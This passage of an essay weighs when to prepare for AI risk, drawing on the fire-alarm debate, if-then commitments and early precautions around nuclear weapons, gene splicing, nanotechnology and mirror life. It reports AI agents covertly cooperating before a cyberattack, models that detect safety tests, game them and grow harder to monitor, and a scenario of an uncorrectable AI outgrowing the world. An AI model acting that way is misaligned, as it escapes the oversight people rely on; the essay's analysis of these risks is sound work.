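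The AI researcher Oren Etzioni similarly proposed treating some abilities as "canaries", whose arrival would show that human-level AI was getting close. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post in reply, points out that the absence of these abilities is reassuring only if their arrival would still leave ample time before human-level AI. Someone who expects a short gap should worry much sooner.

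### Smoke under the door

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that no event short of AGI itself would make it socially safe to act as if AGI were near.

He started from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If each student had responded as often as students did alone, at least one would have responded in about 98 percent of groups.

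Yudkowsky's explanation is that people try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, so they all see calm faces. He thinks a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expects AI to produce many warning signs but nothing that works like a fire alarm. For example, when a computer beats a champion at chess or Go, one person can say machines have become more intelligent and another can say the game was easier than people thought.

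Even the people closest to a breakthrough may not see it coming. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Two striking cases don't show how often experts make such mistakes. Yudkowsky makes the narrower claim that not seeing how to do something feels the same to an expert whether the answer is two years away or fifty.

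He thought AI researchers were also judging how far away the technology was by how hard their own work felt. But work at the frontier always feels hard, because researchers there work on problems that aren't yet easy. He estimated that one graduate student in 2017 could do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks five years earlier.

Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom had just agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers. One was confident that programs wouldn't reach 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, a test in which a program uses common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50 to 60 percent, and within months one had reached about 70. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this had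 not disproved the prediction, but he took the silence as a sign that the panel had no real model of progress behind its confidence about the longer term.

Surveys have a similar weakness. Researchers at two 2015 conferences gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. A second group, asked about every occupation instead, put it at 121 years. One reader suggested that earlier questions about particular jobs had anchored the second group. Whether or not that explains the gap, expert judgement looks like an unreliable basis for a tracking system.

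Another reader gave an example of a process that no tracking system could predict. If someone rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1, the average wait is always twenty more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. If AGI depends on one last insight that arrives like this, watching progress will give no warning. Hanson expected AGI to take many small, visible steps instead, which people could count.

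Yudkowsky also argued that anyone who wants to wait should have a schedule. If astronomers saw an alien fleet that would land in thirty years, a person who proposed doing nothing yet should be able to list what people ought to do and how long before the landing they should start. Someone without such a schedule, he said, is simply procrastinating. This seems a fair request, and Hanson could meet it without giving up his rule by attaching dates or thresholds to it.

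Nine years later, Yudkowsky looks right about milestones. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists several that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including chess, Go, the Turing test and driving, and observes that AI passed them without general agreement that AGI was near. It suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have served as an alarm if enough people had agreed beforehand on what it would mean. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. That did not lead to general agreement that AGI was near either.

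He looks less right that embarrassment would keep experts quiet. In early 2026 many began to say publicly that an intelligence explosion was imminent, though no single agreed event had made it acceptable to say so. He could reply that the end is very near, since he had allowed that people might start to talk this way then. Experts still don't agree, and Ord and others continue to expect a longer wait.

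### How groups come to act

In a reply, Grace (2021) doubts that people need an alarm. She cites a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people sitting with unconcerned actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was ringing. In a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, all ten people who died were in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. When an alarm does empty a building, she thinks it often works because someone in authority will make trouble for those who stay, or because it lets nervous people cite a reason for leaving other than their own fear.

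In her own account, a group responds to danger more gradually. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, a second sniffs and says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Each adjusts to how worried the others seem, and the group settles on leaving or staying. Embarrassment slows this down, but every person who walks out makes it easier for the next person to leave.

Several public dangers seem to Grace to fit this pattern. A few worried scientists investigated damage to the ozone layer, and in 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence for it. Several countries then banned some uses of the chemicals responsible. Concern about gene splicing, climate change and Covid also grew without one decisive event. The bombing of Hiroshima was about as clear a signal as anyone could send, yet Japan had not surrendered three days later. Grace calls these impressions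 tentative, and some of them come from a quick look at an encyclopedia.

She also asks whether the groups in the smoke experiment made a mistake. Three people who all doubt that a vapour is dangerous have more evidence than one who doubts it alone, and this vapour was harmless. Many of those who stayed said they thought it was steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a gas meant to make them answer truthfully.

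Grace's cases are good evidence that groups can become concerned without an alarm, but much weaker evidence that they do so in time. She admits that the usual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge" of AI. Yudkowsky thinks people may never agree to act before it is too late, while Grace thinks they will agree slowly. This difference matters a great deal if a warning comes twenty years ahead, but if it comes only one year ahead, slow agreement may be no better than none.

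AI produced an unusually clear warning sign in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was running internally, in an environment that was supposed to be secure, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and collaborating, and that members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent a repeat. This roughly matches the escalation Grace describes, in which demanding action is an early step.

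People call an event like this a warning shot because it does visible harm but leaves time to respond. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that there may be some but that people must prepare now to use them. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, engineers knew the spacecraft well enough to find the fault, and six of NASA's seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. The website contrasts this with AI that behaves in ways nobody predicted. AISI's response to its own incident is a partial counterexample, because restricting internet access doesn't require understanding why an agent misbehaved. But it only contains the problem, and may not work on a much more capable system.

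### The cost of false alarms

Warning people sooner is one remedy if they are slow to react to danger, but Hanson worried that early warnings discredit later ones. He gave the example of space colonisation, whose enthusiasts had been saying for fifty years that the time for it was now, and had been wrong every time. He said that when the time does come, people will assume that whoever announces it is just another enthusiast, and may wait too long. He thought AI had the same problem, since some people had been saying for seventy years or more that robots were about to arrive.

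Any alarm sensitive enough to give early notice will often be false. Suppose a danger has a 10 percent chance of being near, and a warning sign appears nine times in ten if it is near and two times in ten if it isn't. Among 100 such cases, the sign appears in 9 of the 10 where the danger is near and 18 of the 90 where it isn't, so only a third of the alarms are true. Responding is still worthwhile if the response costs less than a third of the loss it would prevent, though the public will see two false alarms for every true one.

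There is decent evidence that false alarms do harm. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in a 2009 study of US tornadoes that more people were killed or injured where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. Grace had a similar experience at an Oxford dormitory, where the last of several alarms in quick succession hardly worried her.

Tornado warnings and dormitory alarms tell people to act immediately, though, and a warning about a distant technology needn't do that. Hanson himself distinguished between warning that a pipe in a nuclear plant could break and should be fixed, and warning that it will break soon. Only people who give the second warning lose credibility when the pipe holds. He thought a hundred experts could keep to the first kind of warning, but couldn't control the message once 100,000 fans had joined in.

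His example of a field that has kept its credibility is computer security, whose experts give careful warnings that are roughly right. He added that most firms ignore these warnings because they have more immediate business concerns. So a field can keep its credibility and still fail to get people to act on its warnings.

Early warnings about AI don't seem to have discredited later ones so far. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the 2026 safety report, and twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025. Unlike space colonisation, AI had visibly advanced in the meantime. We can't tell whether governments would have acted sooner if they had heard fewer early warnings. Hanson's fear may apply better to the next few years, because people who predict AGI by a particular date can lose credibility if it hasn't arrived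 by then.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide how much evidence to require before they act. AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" in their safety report, which drew on more than 100 experts and doesn't recommend a policy.

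This resembles Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge worried mainly about technologies becoming entrenched, but Bengio and colleagues add that a bad safety rule can become entrenched too.

Many opponents of early AI laws have asked governments to wait for evidence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took a moderate version of this position when he vetoed a bill in September 2024 that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on an analysis of what AI systems could do and how they were developing. The nearsightedness Ord describes is a good reason to sympathise with this view. Legislators who don't yet understand a problem may regulate the wrong feature of the technology, and a mistaken law is harder to undo than a mistaken research paper.

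The demand for evidence is more reasonable for some risks than for others. Fraud with AI-generated content resembles Hanson's car crashes, so a government can learn from cases as they occur. If an AI system helps someone make a biological weapon, the first conclusive evidence might be an epidemic. Anyone who asks for evidence about that risk needs to say what would count as evidence short of an attack.

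AI companies also hold much of the evidence, and they have limited reason to publish results that would justify regulating them. A law that requires companies to report incidents or let outsiders test their models restricts development very little, and it is fairly easy to repeal if nothing alarming turns up. It also helps people notice problems sooner. People who want policy to follow evidence ought to support such laws early, even if they oppose stronger ones.

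### Deciding in advance

A trigger is a warning sign that people name beforehand and tie to an agreed response. Grace's essay suggests this might help because someone who writes a fire policy months before any fire doesn't look frightened, and people who follow it can say they are only obeying the rules. She jokingly proposed sirens in every building that would sound when GPT-7 appeared and continue until the authorities had checked that it was safe.

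Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave the idea its usual name in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay development or release if they aren't ready. In his main example, the ability is guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the safeguard is making sure users can't easily get such guidance. Anthropic had already published a policy of this kind in September 2023.

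Both sides of the dispute about waiting can accept triggers: Hanson's followers because nobody has to do much until the ability appears, and people who fear delay because the argument about whether to act happens beforehand. Triggers also provide the kind of schedule Yudkowsky asked for, though with abilities instead of dates. But they don't shorten the work of developing safeguards. A company that promises to have a safeguard ready when a model becomes dangerous still has to invent it, and if that takes longer than training the model, the company has to stop or break its promise.

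Developers have kept some of these promises. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies tested new models and couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, so they added safeguards before release without waiting for proof. A trigger ought to work this way under uncertainty, although extra safeguards cost a company much less than a long delay would have.

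Competition has weakened the promises that are harder to keep. OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to unilaterally stop training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready. It argued that the world might be less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on. The argument may well be correct, but it also applied in 2023, and it suggests that a single company can't credibly commit to a response that would make it fall behind its competitors.

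Governments have started to make some of these decisions themselves. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to assess it. Officials had earlier told Anthropic to restrict its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of their hacking abilities. Here the government decided when an ability called for restrictions, instead of leaving that to the companies' frameworks.

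This solves part of the competition problem, because a government can restrain every developer in its country at once. But the White House has declined to publish its framework for evaluating advanced models. Secrecy may make the tests harder to game, but it also means outsiders can't tell which abilities will trigger a response, prepare for it, or notice if officials fail to respond. Most of the companies' commitments were still voluntary in early 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into law.

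### Models that suspect a test

Most triggers for AI depend on tests, and a test gives a warning only if a model behaves in it roughly as it would in use. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". OpenAI says its newer models can often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

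A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently, but in the worst case a dangerous model would pass any test it recognised. Suppose a tester thinks a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and the test catches a dangerous model 80 percent of the time when the model doesn't recognise it. If the model never recognises the test, a pass lowers the chance of danger from 20 percent to about 5 percent. If the model recognises the test nine times in ten, a pass lowers the chance only to about 19 percent, which is almost no reassurance.

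A failed test is still informative, since a model that misbehaves while it suspects it is being tested gives its developer good reason to worry. But if a trigger never fires, the model may be safe or may be behaving well only because it suspects a test, and the tester can't easily tell which.

Developers can look for other signs. They can make test environments more realistic. OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and uses AI agents to look for misbehaviour. A common method, described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), is to have one AI system read another's actions and written reasoning and block anything harmful. This method is getting harder as well. AISI warned in May 2026 that such oversight was likely to erode. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties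 that make a model easy to monitor were weakening in AISI's tests, some faster than the institute had expected.

Monitoring a system in use also tends to give later warning than testing it before release, because the system is already acting in the world. If tests lose their value, people will have less time between warning and harm, so they will need to have done more of the work beforehand. Building better tests and monitors is part of that early work, and the case for it holds even on Hanson's view, because people who plan to wait for a sign need to be able to see it.

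## Early work on nuclear weapons, gene splicing, nanotechnology and mirror life

Scientists have sometimes worked on a technology's dangers before it had harmed anyone. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about atomic bombs in 1933, five years before anyone knew that a uranium atom could split. Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, about two years after the first ones. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned of microscopic machines that could copy themselves without limit, and nobody has built one yet. In 2024 a group of scientists asked their colleagues not to create mirror life, which is probably ten to thirty years away.

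Katja Grace studied the nuclear weapons and gene splicing cases for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. She wanted to know whether efforts like MIRI's were unrealistically ambitious. As Grace explained in *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), these efforts concerned an unfamiliar danger at least fifteen years away, few eminent scientists were worried about it, and there were few chances to learn from failure. She therefore looked for past efforts with the same handicaps. MIRI presumably hoped for encouraging examples, but neither case turned out to be a very good one.

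### Szilard's patent

Szilard realised that if an element released two neutrons whenever one neutron struck it, each reaction could set off two more. The resulting chain reaction might power industry or a bomb. He knew of no such element, but applied for a British patent in 1934 and persuaded the government to keep it secret. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, describes how Szilard also tried to recruit other physicists. In 1935 he proposed that they share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that action would seem premature to many people until it was "too late to take any action".

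Leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the version he had in mind. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, examines the patent on his blog, Restricted Data. In Szilard's main example, carbon and beryllium pass neutrons back and forth, some of them in bound pairs that nobody had observed. Each reaction would set off only one more, so the process couldn't grow into an explosion. Szilard also suggested reactions that might multiply, but he had no evidence that any element behaved that way. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable in 1934 to dismiss the patent as too speculative.

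Szilard's precaution is a good example of the nearsightedness Ord describes. Szilard was right about the general danger but wrong about nearly every detail, so his patent, which stayed secret until 1949, contained nothing of practical use to a bomb-maker. It isn't clear whether he wanted to hide the idea or interest the military in it, and according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's study of Szilard, the patent did neither.

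The thinking behind the patent was more useful. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein says the patent helped keep Szilard interested in the subject. When news of fission reached Szilard in January 1939, he saw at once that it might be the reaction he had been missing. This took only five years of one man's attention, and Hanson's rule leaves room for a few such people.

### The campaign for secrecy

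Szilard first asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

By mid-March 1939 the Columbia physicists had found that splitting uranium released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. As they finished writing up the work, German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he agreed to go along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Over the next few weeks Szilard and his friends won over a group in Washington and Niels Bohr, who had doubts. Two prominent British physicists promised support.

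The plan still needed Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. Joliot believed in open science, and he expected someone else to publish if he didn't. He also needed the credit to raise money for work on nuclear power. As far as he knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Szilard had written to him in February and said a cable might follow, but after hearing nothing for weeks, the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. Weart thinks they might have taken the proposal more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written.

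Joliot's group published on 22 April, estimating that each fission released three or four neutrons. The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It led scientists to write to the British and German governments. Scientists also wrote to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, perhaps for the same reason, and official research programmes followed. Weart judges that the campaign nearly succeeded and then failed disastrously.

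Publication was an early choice point, because nobody can withdraw a number that the whole field has read. But other laboratories could have measured it, so I would guess that secrecy could have gained months, and probably not many years. Secrecy might also have slowed the Allies. George Thomson, who warned the British government after reading the French paper, later chaired the committee that reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Wellerstein considers that report the real turning point for the American bomb project, and doubts that Szilard and Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt had much effect on the bomb's timing.

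After France fell in June 1940, American physicists finally adopted something like Szilard's plan. Gregory Breit set up a committee to screen papers on fission before publication, and within weeks it controlled what American journals printed on the subject. Wellerstein regards the self-censorship campaign as Szilard's most important contribution because it got physicists thinking about secrecy and led to lasting institutions. The founders expected those institutions to be temporary, but much of the secrecy became permanent, so this was also a safety measure that people found hard to undo.

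### The graphite result

Weart suggested in 1976 that one measurement American physicists withheld, of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The reactors both sides were planning needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite might work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually took Szilard's side, and the measurement stayed secret.

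In January 1941 Walther Bothe tested graphite in Germany and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. *Piles of piles* (2020) follows the usual account, in which his error forced the Germans to rely on heavy water from Norway, a supply that Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted. If that account is right, the Germans could have used Fermi's number to correct a very damaging mistake.

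In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reject that account. They recalculated the wartime measurements using modern data and found that Bothe had overstated the absorption by about a fifth. Even after correction, his graphite absorbed neutrons 40 to 90 percent more readily than the grades Fermi considered, mainly because it contained more boron. He was therefore right that German graphite was impractical. The Americans succeeded after finding an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania for their graphite. Germany had received no American petroleum coke since January 1940, and it needed its other coke for steel.

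A German army review in February 1942 noted the impurities in Bothe's sample but judged purer carbon practically impossible to produce. The Germans might have learned earlier from Fermi's number that purer graphite was worth looking for, but they would still have had trouble getting it. Withholding the result was a sensible precaution that had little downside, though it probably made little difference. MIRI's summary similarly concludes that Szilard's efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project on average, but that the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

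Szilard, Bohr and Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, also foresaw a nuclear arms race. During the war, Bush lobbied for international control of the bomb to begin before any other country had one. Wellerstein thinks the scientists were visionary on this. The idea had supporters even in the military, but it lost support as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. Bush and his allies saw the danger in time and had a plausible remedy, but they couldn't get governments to adopt it.

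### Gene splicing and Asilomar

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a tumour virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into the bacterium, but the scientist Robert Pollack objected, and Berg stopped after talking to colleagues. The following year Herbert Boyer described a method that made gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, far easier. Scientists began to worry that any laboratory could make a dangerous microbe, perhaps a gut bacterium that caused cancer.

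A committee under Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on some of these experiments in July 1974, and everybody complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California, ended the moratorium and recommended safety rules. The rules set four levels of precaution according to an experiment's risk and excluded a few experiments as too dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, made the resulting guidelines a condition of its grants. Companies also followed them, though the law didn't require it.

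This happened before anyone had fallen ill, but after the experiments had become possible. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, said they had spent little time on dangers five or more years away. Grace found no sign that anyone had predicted the technique many years ahead or done research to prepare for it. There had been some related thinking about the ethics of genetics, and an earlier Asilomar meeting on tumour viruses, but nobody had spent a decade building a field. The case fits Hanson's view fairly well, since scientists waited until the technology existed, and seven months were then enough to hold a pause and agree on rules.

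The dangers of gene splicing turned out to be close to non-existent. Biologists later learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines as the evidence accumulated. By 2015 the guidelines placed few limits on the research. The clearest lasting benefit was better laboratory safety in general. Newcomers from other fields had been handling microbes in ways that shocked experienced scientists.

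The pause was defensible given what biologists knew in 1974. It delayed some promising experiments for seven months, but nobody could have recalled an organism that had escaped and spread. The rules were also easy to loosen, which Collingridge would have approved of.

It is harder to say whether the rules would have worked against a real danger. Grace imagines organisms that escape about once a month and precautions that halve the chance of escape. If the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, the precautions halve the harm. If one escape would destroy civilisation, the precautions only delay that by about a month. The disabled bacteria that scientists bred for safety were also less feeble than they had believed, which weakened part of the protection.

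Sheldon Krimsky, the historian whose 1982 book *Genetic Alchemy* is one of Grace's sources, criticised the conference for considering mainly the experiments its participants wanted to do. The organisers deliberately left out military uses and the genetic engineering of people, and Krimsky complained that they ignored commercial uses too. The organisers also declined to publish one working group's dissent at length, and Krimsky suspected they feared that a display of disagreement would invite outsiders to take control.

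The participants had their own reasons to want rules that let the work continue. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own experiments had been at stake. Others thought the conference had been too cautious. James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, signed the call for a moratorium and then turned against it. Two prominent gene splicers, Boyer and Stanley Cohen, later claimed that the atmosphere had made people afraid to vote as they wished.

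Berg and Baltimore defended the narrow agenda and thought the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. They may be right that a wider agenda would have prevented agreement, but the narrow one influenced later policy. An organiser of a 2025 anniversary meeting argues in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the 1975 participants treated containment as the same thing as safety. That approach is little help with crops or microbes intended for release.

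The scientists' field was close-knit and publicly funded, as Parson described, and it also helped that few companies were involved. Berg believes that the prospect of commercial products later ended interest in a ban, and he advises scientists to settle such questions with the public before companies get involved. Everyone accepted a seven-month pause, but that is weak evidence that they would have given up the technique for good, even under these conditions.

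### Molecular nanotechnology

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed machines that would build things by placing individual molecules. Some might be able to copy themselves. He calculated that if each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become about 68 billion in ten hours. If they could feed on ordinary plants and soil, they might then consume the living world, a possibility that became known as "grey goo".

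The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, helped to organise a workshop in 1999 that drafted safety guidelines. Their central rule was that designers must never make a replicator that could copy itself in the natural environment. One way to prevent this was to make replicators depend on an artificial fuel or ingredient unavailable outside a factory.

Forty years after the book, nobody has built such a machine. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's assemblers could never work. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering saw no sign that self-replicating machines would be built in the foreseeable future, and thought the possible toxicity of tiny manufactured particles deserved more attention. That year, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing wouldn't need free-roaming replicators, because fixed factories would be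 simpler and more efficient. They worried more about deliberate misuse than about accidents.

The guidelines took little effort, but their value as a precaution depends on what they would have done in an emergency. They were voluntary, so they would not have stopped anyone who wanted to build a weapon. Within five years, Drexler was arguing that careful engineers had no reason to build the machines the guidelines covered. The guidelines' main value may have been to show that a safe design was conceivable.

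The size of the possible disaster is not enough to justify the guidelines. If the work cost a million dollars and grey goo would cost ten trillion, the work would pay for itself by reducing the risk by one in ten million, but the same calculation would justify guidelines for thousands of other imaginary machines. A severe danger justifies early work only if later work might fail. No choice about replicators had to be made soon, and a prototype would probably have taken years of visible laboratory work.

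Whether this was a false alarm depends on which warning people heard. Drexler warned that replicators would be dangerous if people built them, and the absence of replicators doesn't refute that. Much of the public heard that grey goo was coming, and he later said he wished he had never used the phrase. The general thinking in his book seems to me a reasonable use of one person's time. Drafting the guidelines was mostly premature, though it wasted little. The public alarm may have done more harm, if it made people take later warnings about nanotechnology less seriously.

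### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth almost always uses one form of each. A mirror cell would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems and the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might fail to stop a mirror bacterium, so it could spread through people, crops and wildlife.

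*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that scientists first warned against creating mirror life in 1992, yet the EU, the US and China all later funded projects, some as recently as 2019. A December 2024 essay, *biological risk from the mirror world*, explains that most scientists who had considered the question expected mirror organisms to interact little with ordinary life and therefore to be harmless. Kate Adamala was taking early steps towards a mirror cell in her laboratory when biosecurity experts began asking her about it, according to a USA Today report quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.

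In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists, including some who had pursued research on mirror life, published a warning about it in the journal *Science*. A 299-page technical report accompanied the warning. The scientists asked funders to commit to not supporting the research and asked other researchers to pause it (AAI 2025).

Scientific bodies responded quickly, but mostly with advice. Participants at the 2025 Asilomar anniversary meeting signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. UKRI, Britain's main research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady says he is disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed.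 In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that further progress could make mirror life cheaper to create and enable more people to try.

Nobody is known to be trying to create mirror life now. Without the warning, Adamala and others might have continued, but the field was small, with modest funding and decades of work ahead. So far, the warning has led a few researchers to change direction and made a larger number aware of the danger. That is a useful result for two years' work, but no one has yet had to give up much to comply.

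Mirror life meets the four tests for an early choice point better than the other cases do. The chance to choose ends before the harm is visible, because the first clear evidence of harm might be an organism that nobody could recall. The effect would last, since the organism would reproduce. Scientists and funders can influence the choice while the work still needs specialised laboratories. Their existing knowledge of immune systems and bacteria also gives them decent grounds for judging which option is safer, whereas Szilard had no comparable knowledge of fission in 1934.

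Someone in Joliot's position today would also give up much less by holding back. Mirror bacteria appear to lack substantial benefits, whereas nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

It is hard to decide where research towards mirror life should stop. Mirror versions of single proteins may make good drugs because they seem to last longer in the body. Other biologists are trying to build ordinary, non-mirror cells from scratch. Both lines of research are valuable, and together they could make a mirror cell much easier to create. A ban on only the last step might come after that step has become easy, but a ban on everything that leads to it would hold back medicine considerably. Slides from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, suggest work on governing the enabling technologies and monitoring purchases of mirror-image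 genetic material.

People would probably see progress in laboratories before anyone made a mirror cell, although AI could speed up the biology and leave less warning. A warning after an escape would be far less useful. Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life, but detection would help people respond to an escape only if they had a way to stop the organism.

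### The four cases compared

| Technology | How far ahead people acted | Early leverage | Closing choice | Expected warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 11 years before the first bomb (patent), 6 years (secrecy campaign) | Very little before fission, some in 1939 | Publishing the neutron counts | Poor, because governments would work in secret | The French published, and later secrecy probably changed little |
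| Gene splicing | Once the experiments were possible | High, with a small field and one main funder | Releasing a dangerous organism | Perhaps illness in a laboratory, too late if it spread easily | A full pause, then rules that the NIH relaxed, and almost no danger |
| Nanotechnology | At least 40 years | Very low | None close | Probably years of visible laboratory work | Guidelines for machines that nobody has built |
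| Mirror life | Probably 10 to 30 years | Probably high, with few researchers and few benefits lost | Developing the last enabling steps | Good before creation, poor after an escape | Some researchers stopped, and the response is mostly advisory |

Understanding the danger well seems to have mattered more than acting many years ahead. Szilard achieved more in a few weeks of 1939 than in the five years before, because after the discovery of fission he knew which experiments mattered. Drexler had decades but no machine to study. The scientists worried about mirror life also have decades, but biologists already understand the components of the danger fairly well.

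### Which cases people remember

Four cases are too few to yield a success rate, and historians and campaigners didn't pick them at random. AI Impacts keeps a list of early efforts against predicted dangers, but so far it has mainly examined how well each one fits that description and has left for later whether it succeeded. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* began with only one case in which scientists had called for a moratorium while they met to sort out the issues, and ended with at least two and several other contenders. When Grace asked Wellerstein for other people who had predicted a problem many years ahead and done something useful about it, he named predictions of rocket warfare and the hydrogen bomb, but could think of little that anyone had done except invest in the weapons.

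People also remember correct warnings more readily than mistaken ones. Suppose 200 experts each warn of a different danger, and ten are right. If historians write about eight of those ten and ten of the 190 who were wrong, 44 percent of the famous warnings will be correct, compared with 5 percent of all the warnings. Biographers can create a similar bias when they choose which of one person's ideas to include. Szilard seems prophetic if a biographer keeps the chain reaction and leaves out his mistaken idea about paired neutrons, and Wellerstein complains that popular histories do roughly that.

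Grace noticed the same problem in her own study. She found that nearly every step scientists took around Asilomar achieved its immediate aim, but she had chosen which steps to examine after the fact, because they seemed important. A fairer test would start from a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew how they would turn out.

Successful prevention can also leave little trace, which biases the record in the other direction. If Berg had dropped his experiment and nobody had found an easier method, few people would remember Pollack's objection. Engineers and scientists must sometimes talk each other out of bad ideas without writing anything down. We don't know how common this is, so we can't tell whether the famous cases make early work look better or worse than it is.

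Even a well-documented case can be ambiguous if the disaster never happens. Suppose a technology had a 10 percent chance of being catastrophic, and precautions had a 50 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe. If no catastrophe occurs, there is still about a 5 percent chance that the danger was real and the precautions worked. The evidence on gene splicing is clearer, because the NIH relaxed its rules step by step and nothing terrible happened. Nobody can safely test mirror life that way, so if scientists succeed in preventing it, there may never be direct proof that they needed to.

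## The argument from a sudden jump in AI

Biologists fear mirror life partly because nobody could recall an organism that had spread. The oldest argument for treating AI as an exception to waiting has a similar basis. Eliezer Yudkowsky put it to Hanson when they shared a blog, more than ten years before the AI Impacts interview. It has four premises:

1. One AI system could outgrow the rest of the world very fast.
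2. Nobody could correct the system afterwards.
3. Nobody can foresee when this will happen.
4. Work done beforehand can make the system's design safer.

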